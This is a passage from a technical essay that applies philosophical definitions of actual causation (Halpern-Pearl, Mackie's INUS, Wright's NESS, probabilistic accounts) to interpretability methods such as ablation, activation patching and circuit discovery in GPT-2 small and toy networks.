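| None (total effect) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D and B (direct effect) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Y changes in only one of the four cases, but AC2 needs only one, so A is a cause. D is also a cause, even with no other units held fixed. B is not a cause, because it was off and switching it on cannot turn Y off. The results are the same for the variant in which B reads D, whereas the test based on chains of dependence counted A as a cause in only one of the two networks.

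In the two-copy network, B is on, so freezing it keeps Y on when we remove A. No choice of W makes A a cause by itself. Setting both copies to 0 turns Y off, so A and B are jointly a cause and each is part of it. The 2005 version lets us set B to 0, and Y then depends on A. The same argument works for B, so each copy is a cause by itself.

| Network | Causes of Y = 1, 2015 version | Causes of Y = 1, 2005 version |
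|---|---|---|
| Two-copy | X; A and B jointly | X; A; B |
| Backup (B reads A) | X; A; D | X; A; D |
| Variant (B reads D) | X; A; D | X; A; D |

Halpern sees arguments for both treatments of the two copies. Calling each copy a cause is closer to ordinary speech, but the 2015 version distinguishes Y = A OR B from Y = A AND B. It counts each unit as a cause by itself only in the AND case, while the 2005 version does so in both. Halpern also proves that every part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the 2005 version, though the converse is false.

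### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions do not tell us how much a cause mattered. Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure for this, which Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains with an election. The degree of responsibility is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. If someone wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters must switch before any single remaining vote is decisive, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1. Anything that is not a cause gets 0.

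In the two-copy network, we must turn one copy off before Y depends on the other, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. If five heads each add 1 to a margin of 5, each has a responsibility of 1/5, because we must remove four before the model's answer depends on the fifth.

In the backup network, D has a responsibility of 1 and B has 0. A's score is less clear, because Y depends on A only while we hold B at 0, its actual value. Halpern gives a degree of 1 only to direct dependence, which implies that holding B counts as a change and that A gets 1/2. One of two copies also gets 1/2, so we cannot tell from that score whether a unit preempted a backup or acted alongside a duplicate.

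A related measure, the degree of blame, averages a person's responsibility over the situations they consider possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Averaging each head's effect over many prompts can similarly spread credit among heads that acted on different prompts.

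### Freezing heads in a trained model

Path patching freezes all other heads at their original activations, which is one choice of W among many. In the backup network, it would fail to identify A as a cause, because A reaches Y only through D and B, and path patching freezes both. Ordinary ablation would also miss A, so a unit can be a cause even when its total and direct effects are both zero.

Testing one path at a time has a similar weakness. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock once proposed that a cause is something the outcome depends on along a single path when everything off that path is held fixed. Halpern refutes this with the two-copy network, using different variable names. When the path through A is tested, B is held on and keeps Y on, and testing the path through B gives the same result. The proposal therefore implies that the input X did not cause Y, even though Y depends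 on X.

Another proposal, by Ned Hall, lets off-path variables change as long as every variable on the path keeps its actual value. In Halpern's counterexample, two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote, and a machine counts the votes. The result depends on the first vote only if the second is removed, but removing it changes the count from 2 to 1. The count is on the path, so neither vote is a cause under Hall's rule. The rule would have the same problem in a transformer, where attention heads also affect the output through a running sum.

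Gong and colleagues ran a test on GPT-2 small that closely matches AC2. They removed the three name movers and froze the eight backup heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. Removing the name movers alone lowered the margin for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29, and freezing the backups lowered it by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. With the backups held fixed, the name movers therefore account for 0.85 of the margin instead of 0.28. This makes them causes of the size of the margin but not of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", because "Mary" is still more than five times as probable at a margin of 1.72.

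Freezing more heads would show a larger effect. Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The 133 other heads changed by slightly more in total than the backups did. If all of them had kept their original contributions, removing the name movers would have left an average margin of only about 0.05, ignoring changes in the MLPs and the final rescaling. With an average so close to zero, the preferred name would probably change on many individual prompts. Whether the name movers caused the answer therefore depends heavily on which other heads the researcher freezes, and the definition allows any choice under which removing the name movers changes the answer.

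### Finding units that matter after others are gone

The main method in the same paper, conditional co-ablation, reverses this procedure. It removes a primary set of units S, such as the name movers, and looks for other units that have become more important. For each candidate unit u, it compares two effects on the logits:

- δ(u) = logits of the intact model − logits with u removed
- δ(u | S) = logits with S removed − logits with S and u removed

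The score is the increase in the size of the effect:

score(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u))

Here E(v) is the average over prompts of Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i and v̄ is the average of v weighted by those probabilities. This measure gives more weight to probable tokens and is unaffected by any change that moves all logits equally. Researchers can compute it without knowing the right answer.

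Gong and colleagues prove two propositions about the method. The first is that a backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based only on these can distinguish them, although the backup matters once S is removed. The proof uses the formula q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the primary set is present and b is the backup's activation, which is also 1. For values of 0 and 1, this formula is the same as q OR b, so the example is the two-copy network. The backup is fully active, although Gong and colleagues call it perfectly dormant. It is dormant only in that removing it from the intact model has no effect.

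The second proposition concerns interactions. The interaction between units u and s is the effect of removing both minus the two separate effects:

I(u, s) = δ(u, s) − δ(u) − δ(s)

Interactions among three or more units are whatever remains after subtracting the separate effects and all the smaller interactions. The proposition is that

δ(u | S) − δ(u) = the sum of the interactions between u and every non-empty subset of S

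Three name movers form seven such subsets, and the method gets their total without testing each one. It takes two runs per candidate on each prompt, plus two runs that all candidates share.

The next table shows the method applied to the two small networks, with A as the primary set. The last row gives the result of freezing B instead.

| | Two-copy | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in Y from removing B, with A present | 0 | 0 |
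| Drop in Y from removing B, with A already removed | 1 | 1 |
| Score of B | 1 | 1 |
| Y if we remove A and hold B at its actual value | 1 | 0 |

B gets the same score in both networks, although it was on in one and off in the other. Conditional co-ablation can therefore find backups but cannot distinguish overdetermination from preemption. It also cannot identify which unit is the backup, because an interaction is the same in either order. If B were the primary set, A would score 1 in both networks. To distinguish the cases, a researcher has to look at B's activation in the original run or freeze B at that value.

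Removing the primary set puts the network in a state it was not in, which the 2015 definition does not allow. The 2005 definition allows it but still excludes B in the backup network, because B matters in the new state by being on, but AC1 requires the activation B actually had.

The result also depends on the choice of primary set. With D as the primary set, B stays off in the backup network and scores 0, because B responds only to the loss of A. Using the heads that write the answer as the primary set could therefore miss backups that respond to something earlier in the network.

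### How well conditional co-ablation works

On GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, ranked the other 141 heads and checked how highly the eight documented backups placed. The method scored 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ranked four of the backups in its top eight. The best of the standard attribution methods applied to the intact model, a version of AtP\*, scored 0.665.

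They also tested whether removing any three heads would work. From 5,000 random sets of three, they selected the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth and in how much removing them hurt task performance and changed the output. Using these as the primary sets gave an average score of about 0.40, so the method depends on removing the right heads.

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after the removal, which also improves other measures. Subtracting AtP\* scores before the removal from those after it gave 0.938. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers across prompts gave 0.93 without removing anything. This is consistent with the first proposition, which covers only information about each unit separately, but it suggests that backups can sometimes be found without removal.

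The labels came from an experiment that removed the name movers, which could favour methods that also remove them. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five backups using only attention patterns and contributions in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 at finding these backups, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

They then tested whether the method's top eight heads could complete a circuit that lacked the backups. They measured how much removing the name movers changed the margin in the circuit and in the full model, and took the difference between the two changes as the circuit's incompleteness. Adding the eight heads reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. The documented circuit scored 0.30. This test is narrower than completeness, which requires a match for every set of heads that could be removed. A simpler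 ranking, by each head's effect after the removal, reduced incompleteness further, to 0.18, but was much worse at finding the documented backups, so low incompleteness does not show that a researcher has found the right heads.

The evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters on repeated sequences of tokens. The primary set was the four strongest induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In every model, removing the primary set along with the method's top ten heads did more damage than removing it with ten random heads, averaging 6.7 times as much across model families. AtP\*, which does not condition on any removal, averaged 6.9 times on the same test, so the method's large advantage on GPT-2 small did not carry over. In another test, the method's scores correlated only weakly (0.12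 on average) with how much freezing each head reduced the compensation.

### The cost of an exact search

Conditional co-ablation takes little compute because the researcher already knows which units to remove first. Finding all actual causes from scratch requires searching through sets of possible causes and, for each set, sets of units to freeze. Checking one pair takes a single run, but there may be a huge number of them. Halpern shows that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The general problem is harder under the 2005 definition than under the 2015 one.

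Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, developed an exact search for the 2015 definition. Each variable can belong to the candidate cause, stay frozen or respond freely, so n variables allow up to 3ⁿ combinations. To avoid checking them all, the algorithm:

1. takes candidate causes in order of size, skipping any that contain a cause it has already found;
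2. calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output that cover every way of freezing the other variables;
3. rejects the candidate if the bounds show that the prediction cannot change, and accepts it if the prediction must change;
4. otherwise splits the problem in two, with one variable frozen in one half and free in the other, and repeats the calculation for each.

With a limit of three minutes per run, the algorithm found every cause in all tests with up to 28 variables, which allow about 23 trillion combinations. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables, and all did at 34. Searching only for causes with at most eight variables extended the range to about 38 variables, but only 59% of the causes found by the unrestricted search were that small.

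The variables in these tests are features of the input, and the neural network is a fixed function that turns them into a prediction. In one example, a network rates a loan applicant as high risk. Removing the applicant's negative cashflow does not change the rating, because in the model the removal creates an unsecured exposure that keeps the risk high. If we hold the exposure at its actual value, removing the negative cashflow does change the rating, so it is a cause. The exposure plays the same role as B in the backup network.

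Increasing the neural network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units had little effect on the running time, because those units were not candidate causes. If they were, each would count as a variable. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone would allow about 10⁶⁸ combinations, making an exact search over all of them infeasible with this method.

### Choosing the variables and their values

Even an exact search determines what counts as a cause only relative to the chosen variables. Halpern and Pearl call this "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model represents the situation better.

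In an example from Halpern, adding a variable changes which inputs count as causes. Suppose Y = A OR B, and both A and B are on. We then add a variable C that is on only when B is on and A is off, and redefine Y as A OR C. Y still has the same value for every combination of A and B, but C is off in the actual run, so if we hold it there, removing A turns Y off. A is now a cause by itself, and B is no longer part of any cause. Swapping A and B in these definitions would reverse the verdicts. Halpern defends this result by arguing that including C means we care whether the outcome came about through A.

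In a neural network, we can check whether some unit computes C and whether Y reads from it. This makes the choice less arbitrary than in a story about a forest fire, but does not fully settle it. Learned features come from an auxiliary network that the researcher trains, and one such network might have a feature for C where another does not.

Dyrkolbotn (2017) points out in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that what counts as a cause also depends on the range of possible values. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full lethal dose, and he dies. If Julie could have given nothing, Bob's death depends on her alone, and the 2015 definition does not count Jane as even part of a cause. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a lethal dose, both women would have had to act differently to save Bob, so Jane is part of the cause.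 Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's status should not depend on what Julie could have done, and argues that we need independent evidence before treating a possible cause as preempted.

Halpern discusses a similar case in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Only the larger polluter is a cause under the 2015 definition, although the law would typically count the smaller one as a contributing cause too. Halpern suggests using degrees of blame, which give the smaller polluter a share if we are uncertain how much the larger one dumped.

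The same problem arises with ablation, where the researcher chooses the replacement value. Suppose Y switches on when A + B is at least 1, with A = 0.5 and B = 1. If ablation sets a unit to zero, removing B turns Y off, and B is the only cause. If ablation instead sets B to an average value of 0.5, Y stays on unless we also set A to zero. A and B are then jointly a cause, so whether A is part of a cause depends on the value chosen to replace B.

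### Cases that seem to need defaults

Some well-known stories have the same equations as the two small networks but seem to require different causal judgments. In one of Hitchcock's, an assassin decides at the last moment not to poison someone's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. If A stands for the absence of poison and B for the antidote, then survival = A OR B, and both are on, as in the two-copy network. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival, but it is a cause under the 2005 definition and part of a cause under the 2015 definition.

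Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that the equations are not enough, because any definition based on them alone must treat the antidote like one of two events, such as lightning strikes or dropped matches, that were each enough to start a fire. Halpern therefore also ranks states of the world by how normal they are, and allows a hypothetical state to establish a cause only if it is at least as normal as the actual state. People do not normally poison coffee, so the state with poison and no antidote should not count.

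The ranking is hard to get right even in this simple story. Halpern's suggested ranks give 1 to any state with either poison or antidote but not both, so the actual state ties with the state that should not count. The rule allows ties, so it does not exclude the unwanted state. In the 2015 paper, Halpern instead suggests that the two states are incomparable, meaning that neither is more normal and they are not equally normal, which excludes the unwanted state.

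Normality also matters for omissions. In another of Halpern's examples, a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so the 2005 definition also counts their inaction as a cause of his illness. A normality ranking can exclude them because doctors do not normally treat patients assigned to someone else. In a neural network, the definition would likewise count the inactivity of every unit that could have suppressed the output as a cause, and units have no assignments to narrow the list.

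The backup network has its own counterparts. In a story by Hall, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, so the train arrives either way. If the variables record which track the train took, the equations are:

- Right = Flip
- Left = NOT Flip
- Arrival = Right OR Left

These match the backup network with X fixed at 1, as did the story of the boulder and the hiker. Freezing Left at 0 makes the flip a cause of the arrival, just as freezing B makes A a cause of Y. Hitchcock has a similar story in which the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already added an antidote. All three versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of survival.

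Halpern replies that these verdicts rely on abnormal states, such as a train that does not take the left track even though the switch points that way. But the verdict that A is a cause relies on a similar state, in which X is on while A and B are both off. The backup network's equations prevent this by turning B on whenever X is on and A is off. If a normal state is one that can occur in an ordinary run, Halpern's reply also rules out A as a cause.

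A different standard, which counts a state as normal when each unit has its usual activation, could preserve the distinction. If units are usually off, a state with A, D and B all off is normal, so A remains a cause, while the train that avoids an open track is still excluded. This could work for learned features, which are off most of the time. Attention heads have no comparable resting state, so a researcher would have to choose a default for each one, just as they choose a replacement value for ablation.

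## The view that a cause is a needed part of a sufficient set

Ablation and the definitions by Halpern and Pearl start from what happens when a unit is missing, while another group of accounts starts from what the active units were enough to produce. On this view, a cause belongs to a set of actual conditions that together guaranteed the effect, and the rest of the set would not have guaranteed it alone. It is still a cause even if a second set also guaranteed the effect.

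### Mackie's house fire

Mackie (1965) discusses a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit in *Causes and Conditions*. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. Together, the short-circuit and these other conditions were sufficient, but the other conditions would not have been sufficient without the short-circuit. Mackie calls the short-circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

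In symbols, the effect P occurs exactly when

(A and R) or S

where A is the short-circuit, R is the rest of what it needed, and S covers all the other ways a fire could start. A is "at least" an INUS condition if it appears in a formula like this, even if R or S is empty. According to Mackie, saying that A caused P on a particular occasion often amounts to four claims:

1. A is at least an INUS condition of P.
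2. A was present.
3. R was present.
4. No other sufficient condition was present, except any that also include A.

In the two-copy network, A meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, because B was on too. Mackie accepts this result. He says that if two bullets go through a man's heart simultaneously, we would hesitate to say that either one caused his death, and we are free to decide whether to extend "cause" to such cases. The backup network is easier to judge because B was off. Mackie discusses a similar example from the philosopher Konrad Marc-Wogau, in which Smith and Jones commit a crime, but their boss would otherwise have sent other people. Smith and Jones caused the crime because the boss sent no one else.

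Causes are also relative to a background. Radiation cannot explain why one man got skin cancer when others with the same exposure did not. Likewise, activation patching cannot find units that handle only what the clean and corrupted prompts share.

### Wright's NESS test

Courts often ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. Under this test, neither of two defendants is a cause if each did enough to cause the harm alone. In *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, the legal scholar Richard Wright instead requires a cause to be "necessary for the sufficiency of a sufficient set" (NESS). His test has no equivalent of the fourth claim. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called Wright's account the most successful and influential recent work on the subject.

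The test requires only weak necessity, meaning that the cause must be needed for one particular set to be sufficient, even if other sets are sufficient without it. In the two-copy network, the set containing only A guarantees the output and the empty set does not, so A is a cause. B is a cause for the same reason.

### What "sufficient" has to mean

An objection to the NESS test is that it does not explain what makes a set sufficient. Suppose a set is sufficient whenever the effect follows from it by logic and the laws of nature. In the backup network, D is on only when A is on, so we can infer from D being on that A is on. D would then count as a cause of A, although A causes D. Pearl criticised NESS for this reason, arguing that logical necessity and sufficiency cannot express the idea behind the test.

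Wright replies that the test concerns causal sufficiency, which depends on laws that run only from cause to effect. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) interprets Mackie similarly. On his reading, Mackie takes for granted a world full of basic physical causal connections and explains what we assert about that world when we make causal claims.

Structural equations provide the missing direction. If we set D to 1 on the corrupted input, A stays off, because A's equation does not include D. Wright is sceptical of such formal models, but *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) argues that an equation plays the same role as one of Wright's causal laws. The equations are already causal, so this does not explain causation in non-causal terms. That matters little for a neural network, because its code determines which units each unit is computed from.

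Direction alone is not enough, however. Halpern considers a simple definition in which a set of variables is sufficient if fixing their values produces the effect. Suppose Paula poisons Victoria's tea, but Sharon shoots Victoria before the poison can work. Fixing the poisoning guarantees Victoria's death, so the poisoning would count as a cause even though the bullet killed her.

Beckers avoids this by testing one equation at a time. C = c is a direct NESS-cause of E = e if there are other actual values W = w such that:

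- C = c and W = w together guarantee E = e through E's own equation, whatever values the remaining units take;
- W = w alone does not guarantee it.

C = c is a NESS-cause of E = e if a chain of direct NESS-causes leads from C = c to E = e. If the causal model includes a variable for whether the poison takes effect, the poisoning is not a cause of death, because the poison never took effect.

In the backup network, A guarantees D and D guarantees Y, so both are causes. B is not a cause, because its being off does not help turn Y on. The variant gives the same results. Each link in a NESS chain requires sufficiency, not dependence, so it does not matter what B would have done if A or D had failed.

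The drawback is that causation becomes transitive again. Suppose A fails in the backup network. Because A is off and X is on, B turns on, and B then turns on Y. A's being off is therefore a NESS-cause of Y, even though A's being on would also have been one. Beckers finds the same problem in the rock example, where Suzy's failure to throw would count as a cause of the bottle shattering, and calls this unacceptable.

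Under the proposed repair, called CNESS, a value C = c that causes the effect along some route remains a cause only if C has another possible value that would not have caused the same effect along that route or any shorter route made of the same units. This works in the variant, where A = off acts through D and B while A = on acts through D alone, so A = off no longer counts as a cause. It does not work in the backup network, where A = off acts through B and A = on acts through D. Neither route contains the other, so both values still count as causes.

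### Strong and weak sufficiency

*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) combines six meanings of "sufficient" with two meanings of "necessary" to get twelve definitions of causation. One is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, so freezing units at their actual values is a way to look for a needed part of a sufficient set. The set only has to be weakly sufficient, meaning that the effect must occur when we fix the units in the set and let all other units respond.

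Beckers prefers strong sufficiency, which requires the set to guarantee the effect along a particular route, whatever values the units off that route take. Under this definition, A and B are separate causes in the two-copy network, while under Halpern's they are only parts of a joint cause. Both definitions count A and D as causes in the backup network, but not B.

The two definitions disagree more sharply if one copy gets its value from the other. Suppose B = A and Y = A OR B. Turning A off also turns off B and Y, so A is a cause under Halpern's definition, but B is not even part of one. In Rosenberg and Glymour's counterexample, which Beckers discusses, a gang leader orders the members to join in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. Only the leader is a cause of the death under Halpern's definition, whereas everyone who fired is a cause under strong sufficiency. The same structure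 would occur in a transformer if one head copied an earlier head's output and both wrote the same answer.

### Denoising as a test of sufficiency

In the small networks, the corrupted input turns every unit off, so denoising a unit tests whether its clean activation is enough to turn Y on. The table compares this with noising, where Y = 0 means the patch broke the behaviour.

| Network | Unit patched | Clean value | Y after noising | Y after denoising |
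|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-copy | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-copy | B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup (B reads A) | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup (B reads A) | D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup (B reads A) | B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Variant (B reads D) | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variant (B reads D) | D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variant (B reads D) | B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Noising identifies only D in the backup network. Denoising identifies exactly the units that are causes under the NESS test. Patching B restores the output in the two-copy network but not in the other two, where B's clean value is 0 and the patch changes nothing.

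Denoising single units gives a different result from the NESS test for an AND. If Y = A AND B, both units are needed parts of the only sufficient set, so both are causes under the NESS test. But denoising either unit alone leaves the other off, so it doesn't restore the output. Noising either unit turns Y off, so noising identifies both. Denoising could also identify them, but only if both were patched together.

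Denoising can also credit a route that another route preempted. Suppose we add a unit T = X to the variant, standing for Billy's throw, and let B = T AND NOT D. On the clean input, T is on but D keeps B off. If we patch T's clean value into the corrupted run, where D is off, B and Y come on. T then seems to be a cause for the same reason Paula's poison does. Each was enough to produce the effect under other conditions but did not produce it on this occasion. Holding B at its clean value of 0 shows that this is a mistake, because the patch then has no effect.

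### Why to patch in both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing between noising and denoising based on the question. Components that work in series, such as a later head that depends on an earlier one, can form AND-like structures, while components that work in parallel, such as backup heads, can form OR-like ones.

Denoising and noising also support different conclusions about a circuit. If denoising a set of activations restores the behaviour, the set forms a cross-section of the circuit but may leave out components before or after it. If noising a component breaks the behaviour, the component is part of the circuit. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, denoising the connections from "Nobel" to the attention head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore the behaviour. If the researcher instead starts from the clean run and noises everything else, the connection from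 the head to the neuron must also stay clean.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest exploring with prompts that differ only slightly. This makes denoising, which usually finds too little, more sensitive, and makes noising, which usually finds too much, less sensitive. To confirm a circuit, they suggest using a wide range of prompts and noising everything outside the circuit.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) combines necessity and sufficiency in one score, averaged over different choices of variables to hold at their actual values. In one example, a bank rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men, so it rejects a woman with bad credit without checking her credit. The score ranks her gender above her credit, provided the calculation holds the unused credit check fixed. The score also agreed with actual-causality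 verdicts in ten checks, including cases of overdetermination and preemption. Because the method samples sets of variables instead of testing them all, it can miss a dependence that only a rare set reveals.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, apply the same contrast to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. They describe circuits in terms of three gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. They built each gate from a one-layer transformer with two heads, which gave these outputs:

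| Gate | Both heads on | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Noising starts with both heads on and turns one off, which changes the output of the AND and ADDER gates but not the OR gate. Denoising starts with both off and turns one on, which changes the output of the OR and ADDER gates but not the AND gate. The paper's first corollary is therefore that noising recovers all the edges of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising recovers all the edges of OR and ADDER gates.

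The second corollary concerns the smallest circuit that meets each standard. The smallest faithful circuit has every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. To test completeness, Chen and colleagues remove the circuit from the model and check how badly the model then performs. Removing one edge is enough to break an AND gate, but disabling an OR gate requires removing all of its edges. The smallest complete circuit therefore has every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate. A search for a small, faithful circuit will tend to discard the redundant OR edges that completeness requires.

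How much of an OR gate a noising search finds depends on the method:

- ACDC removes edges one at a time and keeps each removal that changes the output by less than a threshold. It discards the first OR edge it tests and keeps the last, so the result depends on the order.
- EdgePruning learns a mask that decides which edges to keep. It also keeps one OR edge, and which one depends on the mask's starting values.
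- EAP, a version of attribution patching for edges, estimates each edge's effect with the others intact, so it finds none.

With denoising, the same problems affect AND gates instead.

### Sorting edges by comparing two circuits

Chen and colleagues therefore find one circuit by noising and another by denoising, and sort the edges as follows:

- edges only in the noising circuit are AND edges;
- edges only in the denoising circuit are OR edges;
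- edges in both are ADDER edges.

This works for the two-copy network but not for the backup network, as testing each edge separately shows.

| Network | Edge | Found by noising | Found by denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-copy | All four edges | No | Yes | OR |
| Backup | X → A | No | Yes | OR |
| Backup | A → D | Yes | Yes | ADDER |
| Backup | D → Y | Yes | Yes | ADDER |
| Backup | X → B | No | Yes | OR |
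| Backup | A → B | No | No | None |
| Backup | B → Y | No | No | None |

In the backup network, Y is D OR B, but the method labels D's edge to Y as ADDER and misses B's edge to Y. The corollaries assume that all of a gate's inputs are active on the clean prompt, but B is inactive. None of the three gates includes NOT, so they also cannot represent A suppressing B. Denoising finds the edge from X to B, because restoring that edge while A is off activates the backup, so the resulting circuit includes the backup route's edge into B but not its edge from B to Y.

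### Tests on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues checked their labels on the Mary and John task by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one AND edge changed the output about as much as removing two, while removing two ADDER edges had a much larger effect than removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this partly follows from the labeling method, because an edge is labeled OR only if noising did not pick it out.

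They then compared ordinary noising circuits with circuits from a combined search that considers both directions. They used all three discovery methods on three tasks:

- the Mary and John task;
- completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year;
- completing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves".

The circuits had between 100 and 5,000 edges, and those compared with each other had the same number. Removing the combined circuits damaged performance more than removing the noising circuits did, as the second corollary predicts. The difference was largest for EAP, which finds no OR edges by noising. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits for ACDC and EdgePruning, and clearly more faithful for EAP. Circuits from denoising alone were the least faithful overall.

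To measure run-to-run variation, Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. On the Mary and John task, noising circuits disagreed with one another more than combined circuits did, by the amount shown in the table.

| Edges in each circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
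| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The combined search was more consistent in every case, including on the other two tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger differences in bigger circuits to a greater number of OR gates. However, the differences are roughly proportional to circuit size, at 2–3% of the edges for ACDC and 8–10% for EdgePruning. With EdgePruning, the combined search also averages two separately learned masks, which could itself reduce random variation.

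The gates that ACDC found on the Mary and John task fit the roles that Wang and colleagues had reported for the heads. OR gates almost always joined edges from components with the same function. Several induction heads, for instance, fed the same later head, which suggests that they were interchangeable. AND gates usually joined components with different functions. Induction heads needed input both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that attend to the previous word. But the three name movers, the best-known redundant heads in GPT-2 small, fed the final output through an ADDER gate, meaning that their contributions mostly add together. Components with the same function therefore do not always form an OR gate. Across tasks and methods, ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than AND or OR gates.

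### Matching the sizes of the circuits

The labels depend on the circuit sizes the researcher chooses. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the method will label them AND. If the denoising circuit is much larger, the method will label some ADDER edges OR. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. Mislabelling was acceptably low when the sizes were about equal, so they assumed equal sizes throughout.

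Because of that assumption, the method will always find equal numbers of AND and OR edges, even in a network that has far more of one than the other. If two circuits have the same number of edges, the number found only in the first must equal the number found only in the second. Chen and colleagues report that ACDC finds nearly equal numbers of all three kinds of edge, but for AND and OR this follows from matching the sizes of the circuits.

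Their analysis also assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output, because further gates in between could hide its effect. They acknowledge that the benefits are mostly theoretical so far, since the combined circuits are generally no more faithful than existing ones. They suggest that the labels could eventually help researchers combine circuits for different tasks. For instance, an edge that one task uses and another requires removing may cause no conflict if it belongs to an OR gate in the first task.

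## The view that a cause raises the probability of the output

Smoking causes lung cancer. Many smokers never get it and some non-smokers do, but smoking makes it more likely. Probabilistic theories of causation start from cases like this and hold that a cause raises the probability of its effect.

Language models involve chance too. A forward pass is deterministic, but it produces a probability for every possible next token, and the model usually draws one token at random from these probabilities. Researchers also average their measurements over many prompts, and some methods average over random choices of which other units to remove.

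### From correlation to intervention

In the simplest version of the theory, C causes E if

P(E | C) > P(E | not C)

where P(E | C) is the probability of E given that C occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes two problems with this. The relation is symmetric, so if smoking makes cancer more probable, cancer also makes smoking more probable. C and E may also be correlated because something else causes both. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable, but only because low air pressure causes both.

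Hans Reichenbach (1956) and Patrick Suppes (1970) independently proposed the same remedy. A cause must come before its effect and raise the effect's probability, and no earlier or simultaneous event may screen the effect off from the cause. An event screens E off from C if C does not change the probability of E once we know that the event occurred. For example, once we know that the air pressure has dropped, the barometer reading does not change the probability of a storm.

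This remedy does not work inside a neural network. The input fixes every activation and every output probability, so once we know the input, the activations provide no further information about the output. In both small networks, for example, X = 1 guarantees Y = 1. The input therefore screens the output off from every unit, so no unit in any network is a cause by this definition.

Correlations can also point the wrong way. In this made-up example, a head improves a model's answers on every kind of prompt but is active mainly on hard ones:

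| Prompts | How often the head is active | P(correct) when active | P(correct) when inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (half of all prompts) | 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Hard (the other half) | 90% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| All | 50% | 0.45 | 0.74 |

The head helps on both easy and hard prompts, yet the model does worse overall when the head is active. Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. Nancy Cartwright (1979) and Brian Skyrms (1980) pointed out the problem it creates for probabilistic theories of causation. Cartwright required a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every background context. A context fixes all the other causes of the effect, except those that the candidate brings about. Without that exception, smoking would not count as a cause of cancer if it made no further difference once the amount of tar in someone's lungs was fixed. Skyrms required only that a cause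 raise the probability in at least one context and lower it in none.

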